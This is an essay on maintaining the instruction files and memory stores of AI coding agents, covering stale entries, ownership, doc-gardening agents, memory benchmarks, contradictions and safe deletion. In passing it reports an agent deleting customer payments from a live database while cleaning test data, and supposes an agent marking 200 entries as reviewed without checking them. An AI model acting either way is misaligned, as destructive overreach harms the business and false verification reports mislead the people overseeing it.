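Most of the advice on keeping documents accurate is about who corrects them and when. The documentation chapter of *Software Engineering at Google* recommends that every document have an owner, because documents without one "become stale and difficult to maintain". When a document has an owner, people can report errors as bugs and send changes to somebody for review. Google also advises teams to keep documents next to the code, change both together, and choose one main version when several documents overlap.

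The chapter rests on the company's experience and does not compare documents that have owners with documents that don't. Its explanation of why documents decay is still useful. Writers do the work up front, but most of the benefit goes to later readers, so writers have little reason to keep their documents current. A coding agent reduces the work of writing a correction, but somebody still has to check that it is right.

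Technical writers often date their documentation. *Maintaining existing documentation*, a post on the technical writing blog I'd Rather Be Writing, recommends giving each set of documents an owner and a last-reviewed date, and requiring owners to review them periodically. A fixed schedule suits a knowledge store badly, because 59% of the paths that went stale in Ghimire and Damian's study did so within a month of being written. A first review after six months would come much too late for these. Checking a new entry after two weeks, again after two months, and less often after that would make more sense, although most files in the study had short histories, which exaggerates how early the errors come.

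An entry is never left stale if the change that makes it wrong also corrects it. UT Austin's *Repository memory*, a set of course slides on agents' instruction files, makes this a rule, so whoever removes a workaround the code no longer needs also deletes the note about it. The evidence that people can do this is fairly good, since most of the corrections to stale paths came in the commit that moved the code. But developers did this on their own, and no study has tested whether a written rule makes them do it more often.

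The slides also advise turning an entry into a test whenever the repository can enforce it. For example, the course has a test that regenerates the schedule and compares it with the saved page, instead of a note against editing the schedule by hand. The agent doesn't need to read the test, which fails visibly if somebody changes the schedule program without updating the page.

Another remedy is to let any reader correct a page, as wikis do. Majchrzak, Wagner and Yates (2013), in *The Impact of Shaping on Knowledge Reuse for Organizational Improvement with Wikis*, explain why companies needed this. When only experts write and maintain the material, they fall into what the researchers call the maintenance trap, in which each new document adds upkeep until the experts have no time for anything else. Discussion forums spread the work over more people, but a reader who finds an error there can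 only post another message below it, not replace it as they could on a wiki.

Majchrzak and colleagues distinguish adding knowledge from shaping it. A shaper adds no new facts but removes duplicates and inconsistencies, moves misplaced text, and makes the wording and structure uniform. In an earlier paper (2007), Majchrzak, Wagner and colleagues, including Ward Cunningham, who coined the debt metaphor, also called this work "gardening".

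They argue for shaping because if contributors don't put the contributions together, every reader must, and readers usually know less about the subject. They report about four readers for each contributor on company wikis and a hundred or more on public ones. A knowledge store has even more readings per edit, since each entry in the invented store gets 1,500 readings a month. Half an hour spent clarifying an entry would quickly save more time than it took if it saved each session a few seconds.

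The survey behind the 2013 paper supports the benefit only indirectly, because it did not measure whether the pages were more accurate. It found that experienced wiki users who did more shaping were more likely to believe that others had used their knowledge to improve the organization. Majchrzak and colleagues warn that shaping can put people off. They cite Wikipedia, where participation appears to have fallen after some editors began deleting articles more aggressively. The wiki tradition therefore urges shapers to start with their own text. Agents can rewrite each other's notes without causing offence, but a developer whose carefully worded rule has changed overnight may stop writing rules.

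### Agents as maintainers

OpenAI has built a gardener of this kind. *Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026) describes a team that spent five months building an internal product of about a million lines, with Codex writing all the code and documentation. The team began with one large AGENTS.md. It failed partly because old rules piled up, agents couldn't tell which ones still held, and people stopped maintaining it. A single long text was also hard for a program to check.

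The team then cut AGENTS.md to about 100 lines and used it as a table of contents for a structured folder of documents. Programs that run on every change check that the documents are current, correctly structured and linked to one another. A "doc-gardening" agent regularly looks for documentation that no longer matches how the code behaves and opens pull requests to correct it. If a written rule still doesn't work well enough, the team writes a program to enforce it.

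The same team cleans up its code in a similar way. Engineers used to spend every Friday removing poor code that agents had written. Now background agents look for code that departs from written principles and propose small repairs, most of which a person can review in under a minute.

The account shows that a small team can run such a system, but not how accurate its documents are. Lopopolo gives no count of the stale entries that the gardening agent found, missed or wrongly corrected. OpenAI also sells the agent. The system depends on a repository that the team organized for agents from the first day, and Lopopolo warns against assuming that other projects would get the same results without similar work.

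An agent assigned to find stale text should do better than the agents that worked around stale lines while fixing bugs, since nobody had asked the bug-fixing agents to maintain anything. But an agent that corrects documents to match the code might propose deleting a rule that the code doesn't follow yet, such as the ban on MUI imports. A team can limit this risk by letting the agent correct descriptions, such as paths and versions, and having it ask a person about instructions, such as this ban.

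Reviewers are the other limit. A person with less than a minute for each pull request can confirm that a new path exists but not that a rule has lost its purpose. Suppose the gardening agent in the invented repository proposes ten changes a week and one in ten is wrong. A reviewer who approves everything would let in about 50 errors a year, more than three times the number of stale paths the agent was supposed to remove.

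### What rewriting does to an agent's memory

An agent can also damage a store by losing correct entries while it updates others. Zhu, Ro and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Your Agents Are Aging Too* with their benchmark, AgingBench. They generated artificial histories of 50 sessions in which facts pile up, such as a user's budget or a project decision, and some of them change. Ten different memory systems saved the sessions. At ten points in the history, the agent answered questions about what it should have known by then.

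The table shows the results for four of the systems when GPT-6 Luna wrote the memory and answered the questions. An answer is outdated if it gives a value that a later session had replaced.

| System | What happens to old material | Facts lost | Outdated answers about changed facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive RAG | It stays, and the agent searches it | 0% | 54% |
| Self-managed | The agent manages its own notes | 9% | 6% |
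| Summarize | The model condenses it into a summary | 56% | 13% |
| Consolidating | The model keeps rewriting the whole memory | 97% | 4% |

A memory that keeps everything also keeps old values, and searches often return those instead of the current ones. A memory that the model keeps rewriting to stay small has the latest values but loses facts that never changed. The agent's own notes did well at both returning current values and keeping unchanged facts, and Claude Haiku 5.5 did slightly better. With the much older GPT-4o mini, the same system lost 76% of the facts and gave outdated answers about half of the changed ones. How well an agent maintains its notes therefore depends heavily on the model, and tests of older models may underestimate current ones.

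Zhu and colleagues also tested maintenance, their term for routine events in the life of a system. After 30 sessions, they replaced the model that writes the memory. Memories that store the original passages hardly changed, but those that the model rewrites moved towards the level the new model would have reached by itself, which could be worse even if the new model was stronger overall. The largest loss, 64 percentage points more than in a run without the replacement, occurred in the consolidating system when Claude Haiku 4.5 had written the first part of the memory.

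A team that lets an agent maintain its store therefore has reason, after a model upgrade, to compare the store before and after the next few edits. If the store is in Git, the team can restore what the new model dropped.

The benchmark is more like an agent's saved notes than an instruction file. In the generated histories, a later session always contains the new value, whereas sessions don't record that a path in an instruction file has moved. The systems also had no separate clean-up step, so the results don't show how well a gardening agent like OpenAI's would work. Zhu and colleagues add that direct questions make memory look better than it is, because accuracy fell when the agent had to use a remembered fact to carry out a task.

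Their method of diagnosis is useful outside the benchmark because a mistake by the agent doesn't always mean that an entry needs correcting. They repeated the questions with a perfect search of the agent's memory, and then with the original passages placed directly in front of the model. If the perfect search leads to the right answer, the entry was fine and the agent failed to find it. If only the original passages help, the memory lost or garbled the fact. If neither helps, the model had the information and misused it. Before rewriting an entry that an agent seems to have ignored, a team can do a rough version of this by hand by checking the session log to see whether the entry was loaded.

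### Owners and dates without human readers

Owners hear about errors when human readers complain, and those readers can tell from a date that a page may be old. A team can't count on either safeguard if only agents read its knowledge store. In Xu and Wu's experiment, Claude Code reported the conflict between file and code unprompted in nearly every run, but Codex almost never did, and both usually followed the outdated convention anyway. Writing "last reviewed in March 2025" beside an entry may have little effect on agents, although nobody seems to have tested this.

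The owner's job therefore has to change from reading the page to answering questions about it. Programs and agents check the page and send the owner only what they can't settle. The UT Austin slides divide the work similarly. The agent verifies the files, commands and assumptions named in the notes and removes what a change has made invalid. The person chooses what to keep permanently and resolves conflicts between policy, evidence and intent.

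Entries also need a date of last verification, backed by evidence. The date of the last edit is a poor sign of accuracy, since an agent can correct a comma and make a two-year-old rule look fresh. A verification date without evidence can mislead too. If an agent marks 200 entries as reviewed in one session without checking them, it only creates false confidence. The evidence could be a command's output or, for a convention, the names of three recent files that follow it.

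The date should also trigger an action when it passes, since no reader will notice. The right action depends on the entry. The following scheme is an untested suggestion.

| Entry | Who or what confirms it | If nobody confirms it in time |
|---|---|---|
| Path or command | A program, on every change | The check fails, so the entry needs no date |
| Description of a convention | An agent, with examples from the code | The entry gets a label that directs agents to follow the code if it differs |
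| Rule about conduct or a migration | The owner | The rule stays in force, and the owner's manager gets the question |
| Note that an agent saved | An agent that repeats the observation | The note moves out of the text that loads in every session |

Rules about conduct stay in force because they may protect against something rare and serious, such as the deletion of a production database. If these rules expired, one could lapse just because its owner was too busy to confirm it. Archiving an unconfirmed note about a port number does little harm, because an agent can still search for it.

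If 40 of the 200 entries need a person's decision and each takes five minutes, one round of questions takes a little over three hours. Most teams can fit in two rounds a year. The decision is harder when the owner has left the company and nobody else remembers why the rule exists. A new owner can then decide only if there is a record of the reason and the original failure.

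## Merging duplicates, settling contradictions and deleting

If nobody recorded why a rule exists, it tends to stay in the store, because deleting it might bring back the problem it prevents. Adding a rule seems to carry no such risk, so stores grow. A larger store is more likely to contain the same fact twice, and a person or agent who corrects one copy can easily overlook the other.

### Why instruction files grow

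Chatlatanagulchai and colleagues found that the median change to a CLAUDE.md file added 57 words, while the median deletion was below 15 words for all three kinds of file they studied. Among the 100 changes they read closely, those that deleted a line came a median of 16.6 hours after the file's previous change, compared with 54.5 hours for those that reworded instructions. Many deletions may therefore have tidied up a recent edit rather than removed an old rule.

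Chakrabarti (2026), in *Why Does CLAUDE.md Keep Growing?*, tracked 247,694 instructions through the history of 1,867 repositories. The number of instructions in a file more than tripled on average (+226%) over the file's lifetime. About half of all instructions were eventually removed, but 67% of those went in wholesale rewrites, defined as changes that remove at least three quarters of a file. Smaller edits removed only 16% of all instructions. In 52 files followed through their first rewrite, growth resumed afterward at 4.8% per commit, compared with 2.8% before.

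Wholesale rewrites remove right and wrong entries together, which may help explain why people in Ghimire and Damian's study deleted four correct paths for every path that went stale.

The older an instruction was, the less likely anyone was to delete it. If people mainly deleted instructions because the code had changed, they should have deleted older ones more often, since those had had more time to go stale. Chakrabarti attributes the pattern to people forgetting why they wrote an instruction and then not daring to remove it. People deleted their own instructions 1.33 times as often as other people's, which fits this account. However, Shanto and colleagues found that one person usually does nearly all the work on a file, with an average share of 96% for AGENTS.md, so people must often forget the reasons for rules they wrote themselves.

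Chakrabarti estimates from the falling deletion rate that 74.5% of instructions would never be deleted. The figure comes from extrapolating a fitted curve and leaves out the rewrites, so it does not mean that three quarters of a file is permanent.

Chakrabarti then tested whether written reasons would stop the growth. A model had to maintain a prompt that met hidden requirements, such as a fixed number of paragraphs, and learned only which kinds of requirement the outputs had failed. In one version, the model could attach a comment to each instruction explaining the reason for it. Later maintainers read the comments, but the model carrying out the task did not. After 51 rounds, prompts without comments were 211% larger than the reference prompt, and prompts with comments were 1.4% larger. Both kinds of prompt met 44% of the hidden requirements.

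Neither version did well compared with the reference prompt, which met 86% of the requirements. In a shorter run of 15 rounds, comments copied from an unrelated task kept the prompts at least as short as real reasons did, so a short prompt alone doesn't show that the reasons helped. The claim depends on comparing prompts that meet about the same number of requirements.

More capable models depended more on the comments. Without them, Claude Opus 5 produced prompts 6.7 times as long as the reference, while Claude Haiku 4.5 produced prompts 1.7 times as long. A team that lets a strong model maintain its store should therefore not expect the store to stay small unless the model has the reasons behind its entries.

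The evidence is mixed on how much length alone harms an agent's work. Chakrabarti cites studies in which models follow instructions less reliably as the instructions accumulate. Hassanzadeh Aliabadi (2026), in *Lessons Outlive Their Failures*, cites a 1,650-session experiment in which neither the length of the instruction file nor conflicting instructions significantly affected compliance. A better reason to limit growth is that each extra entry can go stale, and each extra copy is another place to make any correction.

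### How copies come to disagree

In Hassanzadeh Aliabadi's own repository, for example, several documents gave the number of skills the agents had, so adding a skill made them all wrong. The agents repeatedly failed to update the counts, and eventually a program that ran before each commit had to enforce the correction.

Copied code has the same weakness. Programmers often copy code and adapt it, and someone who later fixes an error in one copy may not know about the others. *Do Code Clones Matter?* (Juergens, Deissenboeck and colleagues, 2009) measured how often this causes faults in five systems, four of them commercial. A program searched for groups of similar code, and the researchers discarded false matches among the groups whose copies differed. Developers of each system then judged whether the differences were deliberate and whether they were faults.

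| Groups of copied code | Number |
|---|---|
| All groups | 1,427 |
| Copies differ | 724 |
| Copies differ unintentionally | 203 |
| The unintentional difference is a fault | 107 |

About half of the unintentional differences were faults. Of the 107 faults, 17 could crash the program or lose data, and another 44 had effects that users could see. All five systems were already in use. When developers could not tell whether a difference was deliberate, the researchers counted it as deliberate and harmless, so the true number of faults is probably higher.

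The risk seems to depend on whether people know about the copies. The oldest system, written in Cobol, had the smallest share of unintentional differences between copies, and its maintainers routinely searched for duplicates when they changed something. *On the Relationship of Inconsistent Software Clones and Faults* (2016) reports a similar pattern in three Java systems. Developers there changed most of the differing copies at the same time and fixed half the faults in them consistently, perhaps because they knew the copies existed.

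Editors of an agent's store get little help of this kind. A person who corrects AGENTS.md may miss the same instruction under a different heading in CLAUDE.md. But most of the differences in the code study were deliberate, which is a reason not to force all copies to match. Two entries about tests, for example, may differ because they apply to different packages.

### Contradictions in a large body of text

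Wikipedia shows how common contradictions are when many people write about overlapping subjects. In *Detecting Corpus-Level Knowledge Inconsistencies in Wikipedia with Large Language Models*, Semnani, Burapacheep and colleagues (2025) drew 700 facts at random from the English edition. Their system, CLAIRE, searched the rest of the encyclopedia for statements that contradicted each one. It flagged 44 facts, and people confirmed 23 of them, which is 3.3% of the sample (99% confidence interval 1.6% to 5.0%). Elsewhere in Wikipedia, one article gave 1515 as the year a French title was created, while a table on another page gave 1492.

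The 3.3% is a minimum because CLAIRE may have missed contradictions. At the same rate, about seven of the 200 entries in the invented store would conflict with another entry. The store's rate may be different, though, because each entry has only 199 others to conflict with, while a fact in Wikipedia has millions of other statements.

In a test, eight experienced editors found on average 64.7% more contradictions in the same time with CLAIRE than with ordinary search tools. The best system working without people scored 75.1 on a scale where 50 is guessing and 100 is perfect. It wrongly flagged facts about different people with the same name, rounded numbers, and facts about different periods. The same mistakes are likely in a knowledge store, where "the server" may mean different machines in two notes.

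A model reading a whole store will also overlook many errors. Hassanzadeh Aliabadi had Claude Sonnet 5.5 audit a repository with 47 known outdated statements and 20 planted errors, each of which contradicted another document, the folder structure or the project's history. A single run found half of them on average, and at least 93% of its reports were correct. An earlier model audit had found 22 of the 47, which probably made this test easier than a fresh one.

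Contradictions are easier to catch when an entry is added. A full audit of 200 entries covers 19,900 possible pairs, whereas a new entry has to be compared with only the 200 already there. If one session in ten saves a note, 50 sessions a day would produce five notes and 1,000 comparisons, and a person would need to review only the pairs flagged as possible contradictions.

### Memory that records no time

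An agent's notes can contradict each other when a fact changes and the agent saves the new value beside the old one, even if nobody copied anything. Many memory systems convert each note into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and retrieve the notes whose embeddings are closest to the question's. "The service runs on port 8000" and "The service runs on port 8080" are almost equally close to a question about the port, so the agent receives both.

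*Eliminating Stale-Fact Errors for AI Agents over Evolving Knowledge* (2026) tests whether similarity can separate contradictions from rewordings of the same fact. In 98 labelled pairs of notes, contradictions were on average slightly more similar to the original (0.812) than rewordings were (0.800). A contradiction can change just one number, which is a smaller edit than rephrasing a sentence. A program that merges any two notes above a similarity threshold would therefore merge contradictions too.

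The paper's system, MemStrata, splits a statement into a subject, a relation and a value, such as "the service", "runs on port" and "8080". If a later statement has the same subject and relation but a different value, the system retires the earlier one. In four tests with changed facts, such as renamed functions and new settings, MemStrata answered 95% to 100% of the questions correctly, compared with 20% to 47% for ordinary retrieval. When the agents could not decline to answer, ordinary retrieval led them to the old value 15% to 40% of the time.

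These tests favored the method because the notes followed fixed templates with one changeable value each. The system split 97% of statements correctly in the templates, but only about 44% in messier sentences. All the results come from one small model. The tests also deliberately left out dates and words such as "old", so they only show how retrieval performs when memory records no time. A memory that stored a date with each note might do much better.

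### When the newest entry is wrong

MemStrata's rule assumes that a later statement is the true one. That is reasonable for a port number after a migration, but not for a mistaken note that an agent saves after one bad run. *MemConflict* (Tao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested six memory systems on both situations, and on a third in which two statements are both true under different conditions. For example, a user moves to another city, mentions a false birthplace long after giving the true one, or prefers coffee in the morning and milk in the evening. The tests used simulated histories of 12 users, each with about 52 sessions of conversation over several years.

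| Memory system | Correct after a real change | Correct after a false statement | Correct condition | Noticed the false statement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MemOS | 38% | 44% | 84% | 24% |
| Letta | 40% | 22% | 84% | 20% |
| A-Mem | 36% | 26% | 71% | 25% |
| Mem0 | 12% | 19% | 77% | 15% |
| Memobase | 41% | 42% | 24% | 7% |
| LangMem | 50% | 19% | 16% | 21% |

LangMem was best at keeping up with changes and worst at handling preferences that apply only under certain conditions, possibly because a system built to update facts treats a preference for milk in the evening as a replacement for coffee. No system detected more than about a quarter of the false statements. Memobase often answered correctly after a false statement but hardly ever detected the contradiction, so a correct answer doesn't show that the memory is consistent.

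Retrieving the correct memory was not enough either. LangMem had it among its top three results for 78% of the questions about changed facts, but answered only 50% correctly.

The conversations and users were artificial, and the memory systems that needed a language model used a small one, so current agents may do better. The benchmark still shows why a single rule cannot settle every contradiction, so a team has to work out which kind it has.

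| Contradiction | Example in a store | How to settle it |
|---|---|---|
| The fact changed | Two notes give different ports for the test database | Check the system and retire the old value |
| One entry was never true | A new note says the tests need internet access, after one network failure | Check the system and delete the false note, even if it is newer |
| Both are true under different conditions | "Use npm" in one entry and "Use pnpm" in another, each for a different folder | Keep both and add the missing condition |
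| Two commands conflict | One entry requires commits to credit the agent, and another forbids it | Ask the owner |

An agent can do the checks for the first two rows, and often for the third. It should not choose between two commands, because nothing in the code shows which one the team wants.

### One place for each fact

The surest way to prevent copies from disagreeing is to keep each fact in one place and link to it from everywhere else. For example, CLAUDE.md can consist of a pointer to AGENTS.md and the few lines that apply only to Claude Code. The best single source for Hassanzadeh Aliabadi's skill counts would have been the skills folder, since an agent can count the skills in it.

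A link works only if the agent follows it, so it should come with a note on when the linked text matters, as in "Before changing the database, read `docs/migrations.md`". A short command that most sessions need is better in the instruction file than behind a link. If two files must contain the same text, a program can copy it from one to the other so that people edit only the original.

Merging existing duplicates takes more care. Suppose the invented store has three entries about the billing tests, written before and after each test process got its own database:

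- AGENTS.md: "Run the billing tests one at a time, because they all write to the same test database."
- The release skill: "Run the billing tests one at a time and allow 12 minutes."
- A saved note: "Since 3 August the billing tests can run in parallel."

A model asked to combine similar entries might keep the instruction that appears twice, even though both copies are stale. It is safer to check `docker-compose.test.yml` first, which confirms the note. The person or agent then puts "The billing tests can run in parallel" in AGENTS.md, replaces the line in the skill with a link, and deletes the note. The 12-minute figure must also be deleted, because it described the slower way of running the tests. If the release needs a time limit, someone has to time the tests again.

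This change affects three entries, and a reviewer can check it in a minute or two. A reviewer can't check a rewrite of the whole store that quickly, and in tests by Zhu and colleagues, a model that kept rewriting its whole memory lost nearly all the facts that had not changed. Even modest merging can lose details. When MemStrata merged near-duplicate notes, its accuracy on unchanged project facts was 62%, compared with 82% when it kept them separate.

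### Marking an entry as superseded

A team can replace an old entry with a new one, or it can keep the old one and mark it as superseded. Software teams do the second with architecture decision records, short documents that each explain one design decision and its reasons. When a team changes its mind, it writes a new record and marks the old one as superseded, with a link to the replacement. A newcomer can then see the earlier approach and why the team gave it up.

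Git also keeps the old text of an instruction file, but an agent has to think to look there. A visible marker could stop an agent from reviving an old rule. For example, an agent might find an old script that runs the billing tests one at a time, conclude that they must run that way, and add the rule again. If the old entry were still there, marked as superseded, the agent would see that the team had dropped the rule on purpose. No experiment has tested this benefit, but labels seem to affect which version a model uses. In an earlier version of the MemStrata tests, some old facts had a text marker showing their status, and removing it lowered the accuracy of the competing methods by up to 14 percentage points.

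Superseded entries should not load in every session, since they would take up space and some agents might still follow them. They can go in a separate file that agents search when they need the history. The note marking an entry as superseded has to be on the same line as the old text, because a text search usually returns only the matching line and an agent could miss a warning two lines above it. For example, a search for "billing tests" should return "Superseded on 3 August: run the billing tests one at a time".

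MemStrata uses the same principle for notes. It records when each value became valid, when it stopped being valid and what replaced it, and leaves retired values out of ordinary searches. The researchers have not yet tested it on questions about the past, such as which port the service used in May.

### An entry unused for 90 days

Superseding applies when a newer entry replaces an old one. Other entries fall out of use, and usage data can help find them. Software teams use similar evidence to remove dead code and old feature flags, which are switches that turn a feature on or off. A program can check whether other code refers to a function and whether the function has run recently. The evidence is weaker for text, because no program can list all the situations in which a sentence might matter.

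How to measure use also depends on the part of the store. A log shows when an agent loaded a skill or searched for a note, but an instruction file loads in every session. In the invented repository, each line of the file would show 4,500 uses in 90 days, even if it influenced no session. The team would instead have to check whether agents did what the line says, for example whether any of them ran the command in it.

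Suppose a report lists two items with no sign of use for 90 days. One is a skill for exporting invoices to an accounting program. The other is a line in AGENTS.md: "Never delete rows from the live `payments` table." The skill may be obsolete because the company has changed its accounting program. The rule may matter only when an agent is cleaning up data and has access to the live database.

Ninety days without use is weaker evidence against keeping an entry if the entry would rarely be needed anyway. If needs arise at random, the chance of seeing none in that time is e^(−n), where n is the number expected.

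| How often the entry is needed | Expected in 90 days | Chance of none in 90 days |
|---|---|---|
| Once a week | 12.9 | Practically zero |
| Once a month | 3 | 5% |
| Once in 10,000 sessions | 0.45 | 64% |
| Once a year | 0.25 | 78% |
| Never | 0 | 100% |

If the team initially thought the `payments` rule was equally likely to be dead or to be needed once in 10,000 sessions, 90 days without use would raise the probability that it is dead from 50% to only 61%. For a skill that agents should need every week, 90 days without use would be nearly conclusive evidence that it is dead. Scheduled tasks cause a different problem, because a skill for a quarterly release would reach 90 days without use just before the team needs it again.

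If an agent reads the `payments` rule and leaves the table alone, the log looks the same as if the agent had never considered deleting anything. A maintainer therefore cannot tell from usage data whether a safety rule works every time or is never needed.

A recorded reason can settle much faster whether a rule is still needed. Suppose the admission record shows that an agent deleted customer payments in February while cleaning up test data, and that the team can drop the rule once agents' accounts have no permission to change the live database. The owner can check the permissions. If agents can no longer change the live database, the rule is unnecessary, however often the situation arises. Otherwise the rule stays, and the permission is worth removing.

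Another test is to try to recreate the original failure without the rule. Hassanzadeh Aliabadi did this for five past failures, running each task with and without the fix in a copy of the repository from just before the fix was made. Claude Sonnet 5.5 completed four of the tasks. Without the fix, only one of those four failures recurred, the outdated skill counts. The other three lessons may no longer be necessary because the models or conditions have changed, although nobody had removed them.

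But each version ran only three times. An agent that causes the failure in 63% of runs would still avoid it in all three about 5% of the time. To rule out a failure rate above 5% with the same confidence, a team would need 59 runs without a failure. A 5% failure rate is acceptable for a rule about writing style, but far too high for a rule that prevents an agent from deleting customer payments.

The decision therefore also depends on what happens if the team is wrong. It can archive the invoice skill by moving it to a folder that agents can search but do not load from. If somebody needs the skill, an agent loses a few minutes finding it and the team can restore it. If nobody has restored it after a year, which is long enough for any annual task to come up, the team can delete it. The team could also restore an archived `payments` rule, but it might not be able to recover payments deleted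 while the rule was archived. Without a recorded reason, the team should keep that rule, or better, remove the permission that makes it necessary.

Deletion is also the wrong fix for an incorrect entry that agents still need. In the pyflow experiment, correcting a command saved work, while deleting one did not. A program that proposes deletions should therefore check whether the entry's subject still comes up in sessions. If agents regularly run the billing tests but never use the stored command, the command may be wrong rather than unnecessary.
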